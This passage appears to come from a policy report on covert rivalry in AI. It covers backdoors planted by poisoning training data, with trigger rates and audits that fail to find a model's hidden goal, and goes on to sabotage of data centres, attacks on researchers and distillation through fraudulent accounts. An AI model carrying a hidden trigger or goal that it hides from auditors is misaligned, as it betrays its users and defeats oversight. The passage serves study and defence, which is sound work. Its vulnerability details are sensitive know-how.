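Recording where each document came from is more promising, because it does not depend on recognising the poison. A developer could exclude comments, give less weight to pages that anyone can edit, or look for text that suddenly appears on an old page, all of which Graf and colleagues recommend. If the developer later discovers an attack, good records would also help it find related documents and identify the models trained on them.

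*Be Kind, Rewrite* proposes defending against poisoning by rewriting the training text, which could destroy the exact wording that some backdoors depend on. Rewriting works less well against propaganda. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite poisoned text, it removed the signal from cruder kinds of poison but kept about two-thirds of the false or biased claims.

Auditors who can only question the finished model are unlikely to guess a rare trigger. In the agent experiment, the poisoned models ran the attacker's command in at most 0.06 per cent of tests without the trigger, so ordinary testing would almost never reveal it. Access to more information helps. The Foundation for American Innovation describes an exercise in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. The teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded, while the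 team that could only question the model failed.

That result implies that a developer is better placed to find a backdoor than outside customers, including governments, which usually cannot see the weights or data of the models they buy. A developer could still miss one, though. The auditors in the exercise knew they were looking for something, whereas a developer might have no reason to search.

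Developers can also limit what a poisoned model can do. When an agent attempts a hostile command, security software can detect it, whatever the trigger was. Hu and colleagues therefore suggest restricting agents' permissions, isolating them from important systems and requiring a person to approve risky actions. These measures work best against a backdoor that always produces the same recognisable command. A coding model that adds a different small flaw to each program would be much harder to stop, though nobody has yet shown that poisoned web pages can teach a model a habit like this that survives post-training.

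## How could chips and data centres be disrupted covertly?

A saboteur could cut off a data centre's power or cooling, tamper with parts before they arrive, or hire someone to damage the building. A saboteur could also encourage local opposition so that a rival never gets permission to build. Losing one large site might set a company back by months, but it would delay a country with many such sites much less.

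### A few very large targets

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models how states might build up their own AI capacity and degrade a rival's. Clancy works at the University of Maryland and Naugle at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. They used data on 11 AI data centres from the research group Epoch AI to estimate how much power, cooling water and floor space each one needs. The table gives their figures for six of the sites. Computing capacity is measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

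| Site | H100 equivalents | Power (MW) | Cooling water (litres an hour) | Floor space (m²) | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Amazon, Indiana | 472,000 | 856 | 458,000 | 54,000 | 24.0 |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | 476,000 | 700 | 375,000 | 55,000 | 19.6 |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Georgia | 437,000 | 577 | 309,000 | 50,000 | 13.8 |
| xAI Colossus 1, Tennessee | 276,000 | 568 | 304,000 | 32,000 | 12.9 |
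| OpenAI and Oracle, Texas | 255,000 | 336 | 180,000 | 29,000 | 8.0 |
| Alibaba, Hebei | 168,000 | 540 | 289,000 | 19,000 | 15.1 |

The three biggest of the 11 sites hold 46 per cent of the group's computing capacity. Their share of all American compute is smaller, because the list leaves out sites with incomplete data and many ordinary data centres. The numbers date from early 2026, and some of the sites have grown a lot since. The floor space figures are rough, because Clancy and Naugle assumed that every site packs its chips into standard H100 cabinets.

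An attacker could easily find these sites, which depend on outside services. At the rate in the table, the Indiana site needs about 11 million litres of cooling water a day. If the cooling fails, the computers may have to shut down, and some may be permanently damaged.

Power and water utilities are often easier to break into than the data centres they supply. According to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), most water systems that serve large groups of data centres belong to towns or rural cooperatives with few IT staff and outdated control software. In November 2023 Iranian military hackers broke into the controls of a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced its staff to run the system by hand.

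China has gone further in gaining access, though not in using it. In February 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept a foothold in American energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years. It said they wanted to be able to disrupt those services in a conflict over Taiwan. The FBI identified about 200 victims, including a small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts whose network they had access to for ten months.

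Both cases show that a state can get into the utilities a data centre relies on, though neither was an attack on AI. An attack through a utility would be hard to keep small. Homes and hospitals might lose power or water too, which would bring in investigators and make retaliation more likely. The attacker would also give up access it had been saving for a war.

An owner can protect a site by duplicating equipment, but the American Security Project notes that full protection requires a second copy of everything, including the power supply, cooling and AI hardware. For the Indiana site, that would cost roughly another $24 billion, so most owners will have to accept some weak points.

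### Could $20,000 close a $2 billion site?

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, claim that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for more than six months. The two brothers run Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI and security. Over a year of research, they interviewed more than 100 people, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals and AI researchers. In November 2024 they toured a data centre with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals.

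The claim rests on two people's estimates. One special forces operator estimated that destroying a key component would cost less than $20,000 if the attackers already had the parts they needed. Harris and Harris then asked the data centre's head of security how long it would take to get the site running again. He replied, "A year? Six months at least."

Harris and Harris blacked out the component, the method and the rest of the security chief's answer at their sources' request, which was a sensible precaution. But outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the attack would work or how many other sites share the weakness. The brothers describe no test of the attack. They say the weakness is easy to fix, because simple, cheap additions to the building would block the least expensive versions of the attack.

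The claimed repair time is more believable than the claimed price, because the security chief knew his own site and many important components have a waiting list of several years. The price matters less than it seems to, because a government could easily pay a hundred times as much. A government would care more about whether its people could get in, do the damage and leave without being traced. Harris and Harris offer little evidence on that point, although they want security good enough to make attacks traceable, so that the United States can threaten to retaliate.

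Harris and Harris also told TIME about two attacks they had heard of from officials and data-centre operators. According to Perrigo's article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, attackers stole intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre. At a similar site, attackers targeted a component whose loss would have shut the place for months, but they failed. The article names no company or culprit, so both attacks remain allegations. If the second one happened, it would be the closest known case to the sabotage they fear.

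*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from IAPS, the institute where Delaney works, draws on 21 specialists in computer and hardware security. IAPS agrees that the data centres now being built are not on track to withstand the most capable states, though it makes no claim as specific as a $20,000 attack. No security standard exists specifically for AI data centres. Companies also have too little reason to pay for protection, because a breach harms national security and other firms as well as the company that suffers it.

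IAPS wants companies to share information about attacks and near misses with governments. Most AI companies do not have to report them, and OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the intruder had acted alone. The American Security Project says companies rarely report physical break-ins either. The lack of confirmed sabotage is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be in an industry with compulsory reporting, such as aviation.

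### Tampering with parts before delivery

A state that makes the equipment used in data centres has less need to break in. American companies buy circuit boards, optical transceivers and liquid-cooling parts from Chinese manufacturers. Harris and Harris add that the great majority of transformer substations contain Chinese components. They worry even more about the baseboard management controller, a small chip that monitors a server's temperature, power and memory and keeps working when the server is switched off. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 per cent of the world's supply, so Harris and Harris expect Chinese intelligence to target the company.

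No public evidence shows that any state has sabotaged an AI data centre through tampered parts. The method has worked elsewhere, as with Israel's exploding pagers. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe how the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment on its way to customers and planted surveillance devices in it. That was espionage, but an agency that can do this might also be able to plant something destructive.

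Harris and Harris say that hidden electronics are "known to have been installed" in Chinese-made transformers. They cite a broadcaster's news story, which is thin evidence for such a serious charge.

China has made a similar accusation against the United States. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to proposals in Congress to make exported chips report their location. It published no technical evidence, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or remote "kill switches". Location reporting would not necessarily allow a chip to be switched off from abroad, but a Chinese buyer could reasonably wonder what else American law might require. Even a false accusation could lead Chinese companies to avoid Nvidia.

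Tampering has practical limits as a way to delay a rival. The attacker has to alter the parts long before anyone installs them, and may not know which building they will end up in. One customer who dismantles a part could expose the whole operation. IAPS and Harris and Harris both want to move production of key components out of China, though Harris and Harris admit that this would take years.

China could also slow American construction by shipping sound parts late. Harris and Harris predict that waiting times for Chinese generators and transformers will "lengthen mysteriously" if China decides to keep them for its own data centres. Demand is high and shipments often run late anyway, so a buyer could hardly prove that a delay was deliberate, and late deliveries would not confirm the prediction. Such delays would also make other kinds of sabotage more effective, since a destroyed transformer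 would stay out of service for longer if the attacker's own country made the replacement.

### Hired saboteurs

Delaney ranked damage to data centres by hired criminals as the second most likely tactic. Europe has recent experience of this, mostly connected with the war in Ukraine. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted the attacks in Europe that it attributed to Russia and found three in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. Its count includes attacks that didn't use hired criminals, such as ships dragging their anchors across undersea cables.

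In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a warehouse in east London that held aid for Ukraine. The Russian mercenary organisation Wagner had recruited their ringleader over Telegram. British police caught the men, and a court jailed them. Hiring criminals kept Russian officers away from the scene but did not hide who was behind the fire. In Cormac and Aldrich's terms, the sponsor's role was apparent but unacknowledged.

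Amateurs who can burn down a warehouse could probably damage a data centre too, but they might not damage the part that takes a year to replace. To make sure they did, the sponsor would have to share what it knows about the site or hire more skilled people, and either choice would leave more evidence for investigators to find.

An employee could be more useful to an attacker than an outsider. No federal rule in the United States requires background checks for people who work in AI data centres, though some sites that handle government data have their own rules. The American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insiders caused five times as many breaches as outsiders. Those surveys cover breaches of every kind, so they are weak evidence of how many insiders would commit sabotage for a foreign state.

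A sponsor could also make a hired attack look like the work of people who oppose data centres. The American Security Project reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have thrown homemade explosives at generators and other equipment outside the buildings. Conversely, officials could wrongly blame a foreign government for an attack that local people carried out on their own.

### What Iran gained by attacking openly

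Iran openly struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf with drones in March 2026. Iranian state media said the strikes were meant to find out whether the sites supported American military and intelligence work. About a month later, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia among the companies it might attack next. It then threatened to destroy the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates. Clancy and Naugle wrote in June that Iran had not carried out either threat.

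Iran could make those threats because everyone knew it had carried out the first attack. A state that hides its role loses this advantage. The American Security Project thinks the danger may lead some countries to choose Chinese companies over American ones for their data centres, which would hurt the American industry even without further strikes. But Iran was already at war, so it had much less to lose by admitting responsibility than a state at peace would.

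Damaging a data centre does not necessarily slow AI development. The strikes reportedly disrupted banks, payment services and other customers of Amazon's cloud. An attacker that wants to slow a rival's research has to know which buildings the research depends on.

### Turning the public against data centres

A rival could also try to stop a data centre from being built. This is slower than sabotage, but a refused permit may delay a project longer than a broken transformer would. In September 2026, for example, protesters in Oregon demanded a three-year halt to new data centres in the state.

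OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the best-documented foreign campaign. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users were probably staff of a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. The users asked ChatGPT in Chinese for English comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for higher household electricity bills. Accounts posing as ordinary Americans then posted these on X, alongside links to genuine news stories. The users also had ChatGPT polish internal reports on how to create believable personas and keep spare accounts in case a platform banned some.

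OpenAI named this the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign and found no evidence that it had spread meaningfully. A second Chinese group criticised American tariffs and technology policy. Related accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. OpenAI gave that campaign the lowest rating on a scale of such operations' reach, because it stayed on one platform and most of its posts got little or no response.

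OpenAI has reasons to draw attention to Chinese interference, because it needs data centres and was itself a target. This makes it more credible when it concludes that the campaigns failed. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) also reported that the campaigns seemed ineffective.

X later found more accounts of this kind. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) describes roughly 200 accounts from a suspected Chinese bot farm that tried to turn Americans against AI. IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* reports testimony to Congress that they came from a network of about 200,000 suspected fake accounts. Only about one account in a thousand was posting about data centres, so the topic does not look like a high priority for the network.

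Meanwhile, millions of real people had turned against data centres. *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) compares two polls by the news site Heatmap. In August 2025 registered voters were evenly split on having a data centre built near them, but by May 2026 only 21 per cent were in favour and 71 per cent were opposed. Popular Information's *Republicans insist data center opponents are victims of a “Chinese psyop”* cites a Gallup poll from March 2026 that also found more than 70 per cent opposed to AI data centres in their area. The Chinese accounts were active during this period, so the timing alone doesn't rule out some influence. But higher bills, water use and the loss of land explain such a large change better than posts that hardly anyone responded to.

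Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, has made the strongest claim about China's influence. He told a House subcommittee in September 2026 that American nonprofits supported by a businessman in Shanghai had taken part in 21 campaigns across 14 states, and that the campaigns had contributed to delays or cuts affecting about $23.6 billion of planned investment.

"Contributed to" is vague here, because nobody knows how many of those projects local residents would have stopped without help. Popular Information points out that Lyman used to work for a company that runs large data centres. He also told the subcommittee that many Americans have genuine concerns. Masley, who is generally sceptical, accepts that groups funded in this way have blocked data centres in one or two places. That would be a real effect, but a group can accept money from a sympathetic businessman without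 taking orders from the Chinese government.

Some of the accusations had no evidence to support them. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, describes how Kevin O'Leary, the lead investor in a planned data centre in Utah, said he had "irrefutable" evidence that the protest's organisers were working for China. He later said he had none, and now faces a defamation lawsuit. Brumfiel (2026), in *The theory taking the rich by storm*, found that other investors made similar claims but could not link their opponents to China.

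China does have a record of such campaigns. In 2022 a pro-Chinese network of fake accounts attacked the mining company Lynas over its plan to build a rare-earths plant in Texas, then attacked two other companies that planned to produce rare earths in North America. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, cites this precedent in *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) and calls for sanctions on the contractors who run such operations.

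A campaign like this is cheap for the sponsor and easy to deny, because the fake accounts repeat what real residents already believe. That also makes it hard for the sponsor to tell whether the campaign has achieved anything. Exposure may even help the companies the sponsor wanted to hurt, by giving them an excuse to dismiss all their opponents as foreign agents.

### How much delay could an attack buy?

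A publicly available simulation of physical strikes on AI compute estimates how much an attacker would have to destroy to delay a country's AI development. It uses forecasts of American and Chinese computing capacity in which China's share of the world total falls to 9 per cent by the time of an attack. It assumes that more compute also speeds up improvements in software, and that the victim keeps building at the planned rate, although an attack might frighten off investors.

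In the simulation, destroying between 50 and 90 per cent of a country's compute at once causes little delay, because new chips soon outnumber the ones it lost. Destroying the few factories that make and package advanced chips raises the maximum delay nearly tenfold, but this works best before the country has installed most of the chips it needs. The longest delays come from doing both and then destroying 90 per cent of all new compute every month. Even so, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by more than three years.

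The victim can also reduce the delay by concentrating its surviving compute. If the government gives 90% of it to the leading company, that almost cancels out the effect of a combined attack on data centres and chip factories. After a smaller attack, the leading company could end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

A simpler calculation shows why the losses fade. Suppose that a country's compute triples every year, which is the top of the range Clancy and Naugle give for growth in training needs. If it has 1 unit today, it will have 3 in a year and 9 in two years. An attacker destroys a share f of today's compute, but new chips keep arriving on schedule. After t years the country has 3ᵗ − f units, and its delay is

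delay = t − log₃(3ᵗ − f)

| Share destroyed | Delay at once | Delay after one year | Delay after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 days | 6 days | 2 days |
| 50% | 8 months | 2 months | 19 days |
| 90% | 2 years and 1 month | 4 months | 5 weeks |

A covert attack would probably resemble the one in the first row of the table. The simulation's larger attacks involve several dozen targets, and nobody could hit that many data centres and factories without starting a search for the culprit. One well-chosen site might hold 5 per cent of a country's compute. Losing it permanently would set the country back by about two and a half weeks at first, and by less as new sites opened.

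Chip factories are in theory a better target than data centres, because there are so few of them and every data centre depends on their chips. But most of the leading factories are in Taiwan, so an attack would involve another government. If China were the attacker, it could also hurt itself, since it still relies partly on chips from those factories.

A single company that trains its next model at one site and loses that site for six months could fall six months behind, unless it can rent or borrow chips elsewhere. The American Security Project reports that demand for AI compute already exceeds supply, so replacements would be hard to find at short notice. A company with several large sites could move the work and lose much less time.

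Covert attacks on data centres therefore make most sense against one leading company whose rivals are close behind. National security specialists described a hypothetical plan to Harris and Harris in which China would wait until an American developer was close to superintelligence, steal what it needed to copy the work, and then deniably sabotage the developer while Chinese companies finished the job. The

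 objection that sabotage ends successful spying would not apply, because the spies would already have finished. A few months' delay might be all that China needed.

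## Would rivals attack the people who build AI?

States have captured, threatened, injured or killed more than 100 nuclear scientists since 1944, according to a count by the political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, cited in *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?* (Frazier, 2025). Frazier, a law scholar, fears that AI experts could be next because they too are few and valuable to armies. No public evidence shows that a state has killed or poisoned anyone to win the race for advanced AI. The closest cases are attacks in 2026 on people who make drones for the war in Ukraine. A rival that can reach an AI researcher also has less violent options, and would often gain more by recruiting the researcher.

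### The record against nuclear scientists

During the Second World War, a member of the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, urged its scientific director, Robert Oppenheimer, to consider having a German physicist killed. In December 1944 American intelligence sent an agent, Moe Berg, to a lecture in Zurich by Werner Heisenberg, a leading figure in Germany's nuclear programme. *The Battle for Brilliant Minds* (Rehman, 2025) recounts that Berg had a pistol and orders to shoot Heisenberg if he said anything to suggest that the programme was succeeding. Berg did not shoot him because he gave no such hint.

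The Allies later learned that Germany had been far from building a bomb, so killing Heisenberg would have gained them nothing. A government that misjudged a rival's secret AI project could make the mistake Berg avoided and kill a researcher whose project was not close to succeeding.

Yahya el-Meshad, an Egyptian who led Iraq's nuclear programme, was beaten to death in a Paris hotel room in 1980. Many people suspected Israel, which has never acknowledged a role. A year later Israel bombed Iraq's reactor, so his death had not removed what Israel saw as a threat.

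Four Iranian nuclear scientists died in alleged assassinations between 2010 and 2012, in the years around the discovery of Stuxnet. In November 2020 Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom some called Iran's Oppenheimer, died in an ambush outside Tehran. Israel did not claim responsibility, but Rehman writes that there was little doubt it was involved. In June 2025 Israel openly killed at least nine leading Iranian nuclear scientists during a war in which it also bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

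### Why a state might choose poison

Poison gives the attacker time, because the victim may fall ill only after the poisoner has left, and doctors may suspect a natural illness at first. If a leading researcher died this way, the employer might never realise that anyone had attacked the project. Poison can also frighten other people, such as defectors who thought they were safe abroad.

Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer and critic of the Kremlin, fell ill in London in November 2006 and died three weeks later. Doctors identified the poison only as he was dying, and by then the two men who had given it to him were back in Russia. British police followed the traces the poison had left around London. In 2016 a public inquiry concluded that the men had probably acted for Russia's security service and that President Putin had probably approved the killing.

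In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter. Both survived, but in July a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after coming into contact with poison that the attackers had discarded. The two suspects flew to Moscow on the night of the attack, but police traced their movements using security cameras and travel records, and the British government identified them as Russian military intelligence officers. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats over the attack.

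Russia denied involvement in both cases. The delay helped the suspects avoid trial but did not hide their sponsor's role for long. Poisoning is also poorly suited to combining ambiguity with intimidation, because it frightens other people only if they can guess who ordered it. A state that wanted to slow an AI project would probably prefer ambiguity, but a famous researcher's sudden illness would attract a lot of medical and police attention.

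Both men were former officers whom Russia regarded as traitors, so their cases are better evidence of how Russia treats defectors than of whether it would poison a foreign engineer.

### Attacks and rumours in 2026

Two makers of Russian military drones survived attempts on their lives within a week in 2026. On 29 July an unidentified gunman shot Andrei Cherezov in an apartment building in Tula, according to The Insider's *В Туле совершено покушение на разработчика FPV-дронов «Овод» Андрея Черезова* (2026). Cherezov helped develop the Ovod, a small attack drone. A colleague has claimed that it has used a neural network since 2023 to home in on targets without human help. On 4 August a car exploded near Yekaterinburg, badly wounding the drone factory director Vladimir Tkachuk and killing his driver, according to CBS News' *Russian drone factory director seriously injured in car explosion*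 (2026).

The authorities have not publicly blamed Ukraine for either attack, according to Antena 3's *Șefii fabricilor de drone au devenit țintele asasinilor*, a Romanian account of a Fox News story.

Ukraine says its own manufacturers are in danger too. In August its security service announced that it had stopped a Russian plot to kill the head of a defence company. It said the suspected assassin was a 63-year-old pensioner (Taradiuk, 2026, *Ukraine thwarts FSB assassination plot against defense company head*). In October a journalist reported an attempt on the life of Denys Shtilierman, co-owner of the Ukrainian weapons maker Fire Point, but warned that the information needed checking. Shtilierman called the rumours "slightly exaggerated" (Myronyshena, 2026, *'Rumors are slightly exaggerated'*).

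OECD's *Assassination Attempts Target AI Drone Developers in Russia-Ukraine War*, an entry in an online database of AI incidents, describes attacks on AI developers in both countries and says they disrupted the drones' development. Software wrote the entry, and its claims go beyond the evidence. Of the drones involved, only Cherezov's has a reported link to AI, and the news reports do not show that either Russian attack slowed production.

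These attacks also took place during a war in which each side was already bombing the other's factories. Two alleged plots in Germany are more relevant to peacetime rivalry. Antena 3 reports that German authorities arrested two people accused of spying on a Bavarian drone maker for Russia, in an operation that allegedly included preparations to target its chief executive, Stefan Thumann. In 2024 American and German intelligence reportedly foiled a plot against Armin Papperger, who runs the arms company Rheinmetall. If the allegations are true, Russia was prepared to attack weapons makers in Germany, which was supplying Ukraine but was not at war with Russia.

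In 2026 people also claimed that somebody was secretly killing American scientists, and made similar claims about Chinese scientists. No public investigation has established such a campaign in either country. One death that raised suspicion was that of Nuno Loureiro, a fusion physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom a gunman killed in December 2025. Investigators identified the gunman as a former classmate from Portugal who had also carried out a mass shooting at Brown University.

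A list of dead scientists proves little unless it is longer than chance would produce. In a country with a million researchers, a murder rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean ten murders a year without any conspiracy.

### Would killing experts slow a programme?

Delaney places frequent assassinations above cyberattacks and hired sabotage in severity, but a single killing would probably achieve little. If a project loses some of its staff and everyone else works at the same pace, then

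delay = share of the work the victims did × time needed to replace them

Frazier writes that about 200 researchers were behind the progress of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The table is based on a hypothetical attack that kills five members of a team that size.

| The five victims | Share of the team's work | Time to replace them | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average researchers | 2.5% | 6 months | 5 days |
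| Each as productive as ten others | 20% | 6 months | 5 weeks |
| Each as productive as ten others | 20% | 2 years | 5 months |

Even the last row falls short of the six months Delaney uses as his test. But the formula leaves out the effect of fear. Frazier imagines an attack on a few experts at a party in the San Francisco area, after which some of their colleagues leave the field or move to a country that protects them better. If a fifth of the remaining staff resigned, their departure could set the project back more than the deaths did.

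Companies appear to value a few AI researchers highly, but that does not measure how long the whole field would stall without them. The case for expecting long delays relies on evidence such as a statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A bonus reflects what a person is worth to one company in competition with others. AI researchers publish papers, change employers and share code with colleagues, so much of what they know would remain if they died. Their knowledge is most concentrated when a discovery is new and only a few people in one company understand it.

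Small weapons companies may be more vulnerable. Cameron Chell, who runs the drone company Draganfly, calls company leaders "primary targets" in *Moscow, Kyiv assassins hunt weapons bosses* (Bussey, 2026). Antena 3 quotes him as saying that drone designs often change significantly every 10 to 30 days, so losing one engineer disrupts the front line immediately. He considers such attacks cheap and low-risk for intelligence agencies. Chell knows the industry but offers no measurements, and a company that redesigns its product every month may also be used to replacing people quickly.

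Iran provides the longest test. Its stock of low-enriched uranium kept growing during and after the killings of 2010 to 2012. Within a week of Fakhrizadeh's death in 2020, its parliament passed a law that called for enrichment to 20 per cent and limits on international inspections. The programme might have grown faster if the scientists had lived, but the killings did not stop it, and they strengthened the politicians who wanted to expand it. The effect of the deaths in 2025 is even harder to assess, because bombing damaged the nuclear sites at the same time.

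A state that killed an American or Chinese AI researcher would probably face a stronger reaction than Israel did from Iran for killing nuclear scientists, because the United States and China can retaliate on a large scale. The victim's government might also give its AI companies more money and protection, leaving the attacker further behind.

### Recruiting or extorting an insider

A rival can gain more by secretly recruiting an expert than by killing one. The insider can pass on results as they appear, explain which parts of the project matter, and perhaps interfere with a training run. A murder immediately brings in the police, whereas a careful insider may work unnoticed for years.

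*Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan 2026) discusses how American intelligence officers might recruit people who build AI. Mulligan is a RAND researcher who used to work for the CIA, and his article appeared in the CIA's own journal, though he speaks only for himself. He lists the traditional motives for spying as money, ideology, compromise (meaning blackmail) and ego. He adds that many AI researchers have doubts about their own work, a motive that is unusually strong in the field.

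Mulligan thinks an appeal to help the West beat China would be enough to recruit some researchers. Others consider that contest trivial compared with the danger that AI could destroy humanity, and he suggests telling them that only the United States can ensure AI is developed carefully. A Chinese recruiter could reverse this argument by telling an American researcher that the danger comes from a reckless American company. Mulligan writes only about collecting information, but a researcher who believed the recruiter might also agree to slow the company down.

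A scientist can be extorted into helping an attacker without sympathizing with its cause. Rehman warns that Russian and Chinese intelligence services could pressure scientists abroad by threatening their relatives at home. By his figures, about 69 per cent of Silicon Valley's technology workers were born outside the United States, though only some come from countries whose governments would do this. He suggests letting the most valuable foreign scientists bring their extended families with them. He also wants very strict vetting of Russian and Chinese scientists, but warns against using it as an excuse for racial profiling.

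A source recruited through threats is less dependable than a willing one, because they can report the threat or may do as little as possible. Paid sources may invent information to keep the money coming. Mulligan expects AI to make such fabrication easier by generating plausible reports and forged documents. He also expects it to improve surveillance, which would make it harder for an officer to meet a source unseen. Recruitment also takes time, so it is of little use to a state that has no insider and wants to stop a training run next month.

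A government can also hire a rival's experts openly. After the Second World War, the United States brought in more than 1,600 of Germany's scientists and engineers, who helped it build rockets. The Soviet Union forced about 3,000 German specialists onto trains east. Losing an expert can matter just as much. In 1955 the United States expelled Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist whom it had falsely accused of spying, and he went on to found China's missile programme.

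Hiring a rival's researchers weakens the rival and strengthens the country that gains them, and it involves no crime that would have to be hidden. Frazier raises, without endorsing, the harsher option of stopping foreign researchers from going home. About a quarter of DeepSeek's researchers had spent time at American universities, and he thinks the United States could have delayed the company by preventing their return to China.

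### Protecting AI experts

Frazier points out that the United States has laws and security measures to protect its chips, data, algorithms and energy supply, but no clear strategy for protecting its AI experts. Some famous executives have bodyguards, but less well-known researchers may have none, and some may not realise they are potential targets. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose companies make AI-guided drones in Kyiv, knows that he is one. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that he asked its journalists to reveal little about where they had met him.

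Frazier's most ambitious option is a voluntary programme modelled on witness protection, with guards and perhaps a move to a safer city. He says witness protection costs just over $80,000 per person a year. At that rate, protecting 200 people would cost about $16 million a year, less than one of the bonuses that Altman described. The real cost would be higher, because well-known researchers would not hide under new names. Gathering them in one city could also help an attacker find them.

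He also suggests subsidising AI companies that improve security for their employees, or setting up a channel for companies to tell the FBI and other agencies about threats and planned trips abroad. The channel would be the cheapest of the three, and the only one that would do much against extortion, provided researchers trusted the government with the information. As a reason for caution, Frazier cites the Soviet geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, who travelled the world to study crops but was endangered by his own government, which began keeping a file on him in 1929 and arrested him in 1940.

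Clearer law might also offer some protection. In wartime, armies may not target civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting, but lawyers disagree about when a weapons scientist loses that protection. According to Frazier, the US military's manual treats scientists who work for or with the armed forces as combatants, while a 1989 memo by the military lawyer Hays Parks concluded that killing key civilian weapons scientists would breach the limits on assassination. AI researchers are even harder to classify because the same model may have both civilian and military uses. Frazier wants governments to settle the question before one of them uses the uncertainty to justify an attack.

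## How do AI firms act covertly against one another?

American AI firms accuse Chinese ones of secretly copying their models on a huge scale, and courts have dealt with several employees who left with stolen files. No AI firm is publicly known to have deliberately damaged a rival's model or training run. OpenAI's software agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026, but OpenAI had not sent them to harm a competitor. Firms in other industries have broken into rivals' systems, and one executive paid a hacker to cripple a competitor.

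### How distillation works

Distillation trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. A firm that copies another firm's model this way never sees the teacher's weights. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are the most useful, because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. The teacher can also score the student's answers, and the copying firm can use those scores as a reward in post-training.

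Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about firms that use false accounts to distil a competitor's model, against the competitor's terms. The competitor loses part of its lead and some of the income it expected from being ahead.

### The campaigns alleged in 2026

The Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI sent a memo to a US congressional committee on 12 February, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers and had hidden where their requests came from. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The News International.

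Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published 11 days later, accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers who run thousands of accounts at once.

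MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges and Moonshot for more than 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 150,000, or less than 1 per cent. MiniMax mostly targeted Claude's coding skills. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within a day.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses and from data attached to the requests. It traced some of this data to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched some to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

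The accusations grew in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) names seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them. The totals cover different periods, so the table also shows a daily average.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
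| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These numbers are a poor measure of how much each company learned. A fairly small set of well-chosen examples can greatly improve a model, and many of the requests did not produce new examples. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its requests over one ten-day period to clean up answers it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their own customers' questions to Claude, passed off the replies as their own models' work and kept copies for training.

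Other companies allegedly obtained conversations indirectly. SenseTime bought transcripts from data dealers. MiniMax allegedly set up a shell company that resells access to American models so that it could record customers' questions and the models' answers. Anthropic infers this purpose because the service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and none of MiniMax's. If the inference is right, the shell company is the closest example in these accounts to a traditional intelligence front.

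### How much is confirmed?

The US government has backed the companies. In an April memo, the White House accused foreign groups, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale" copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

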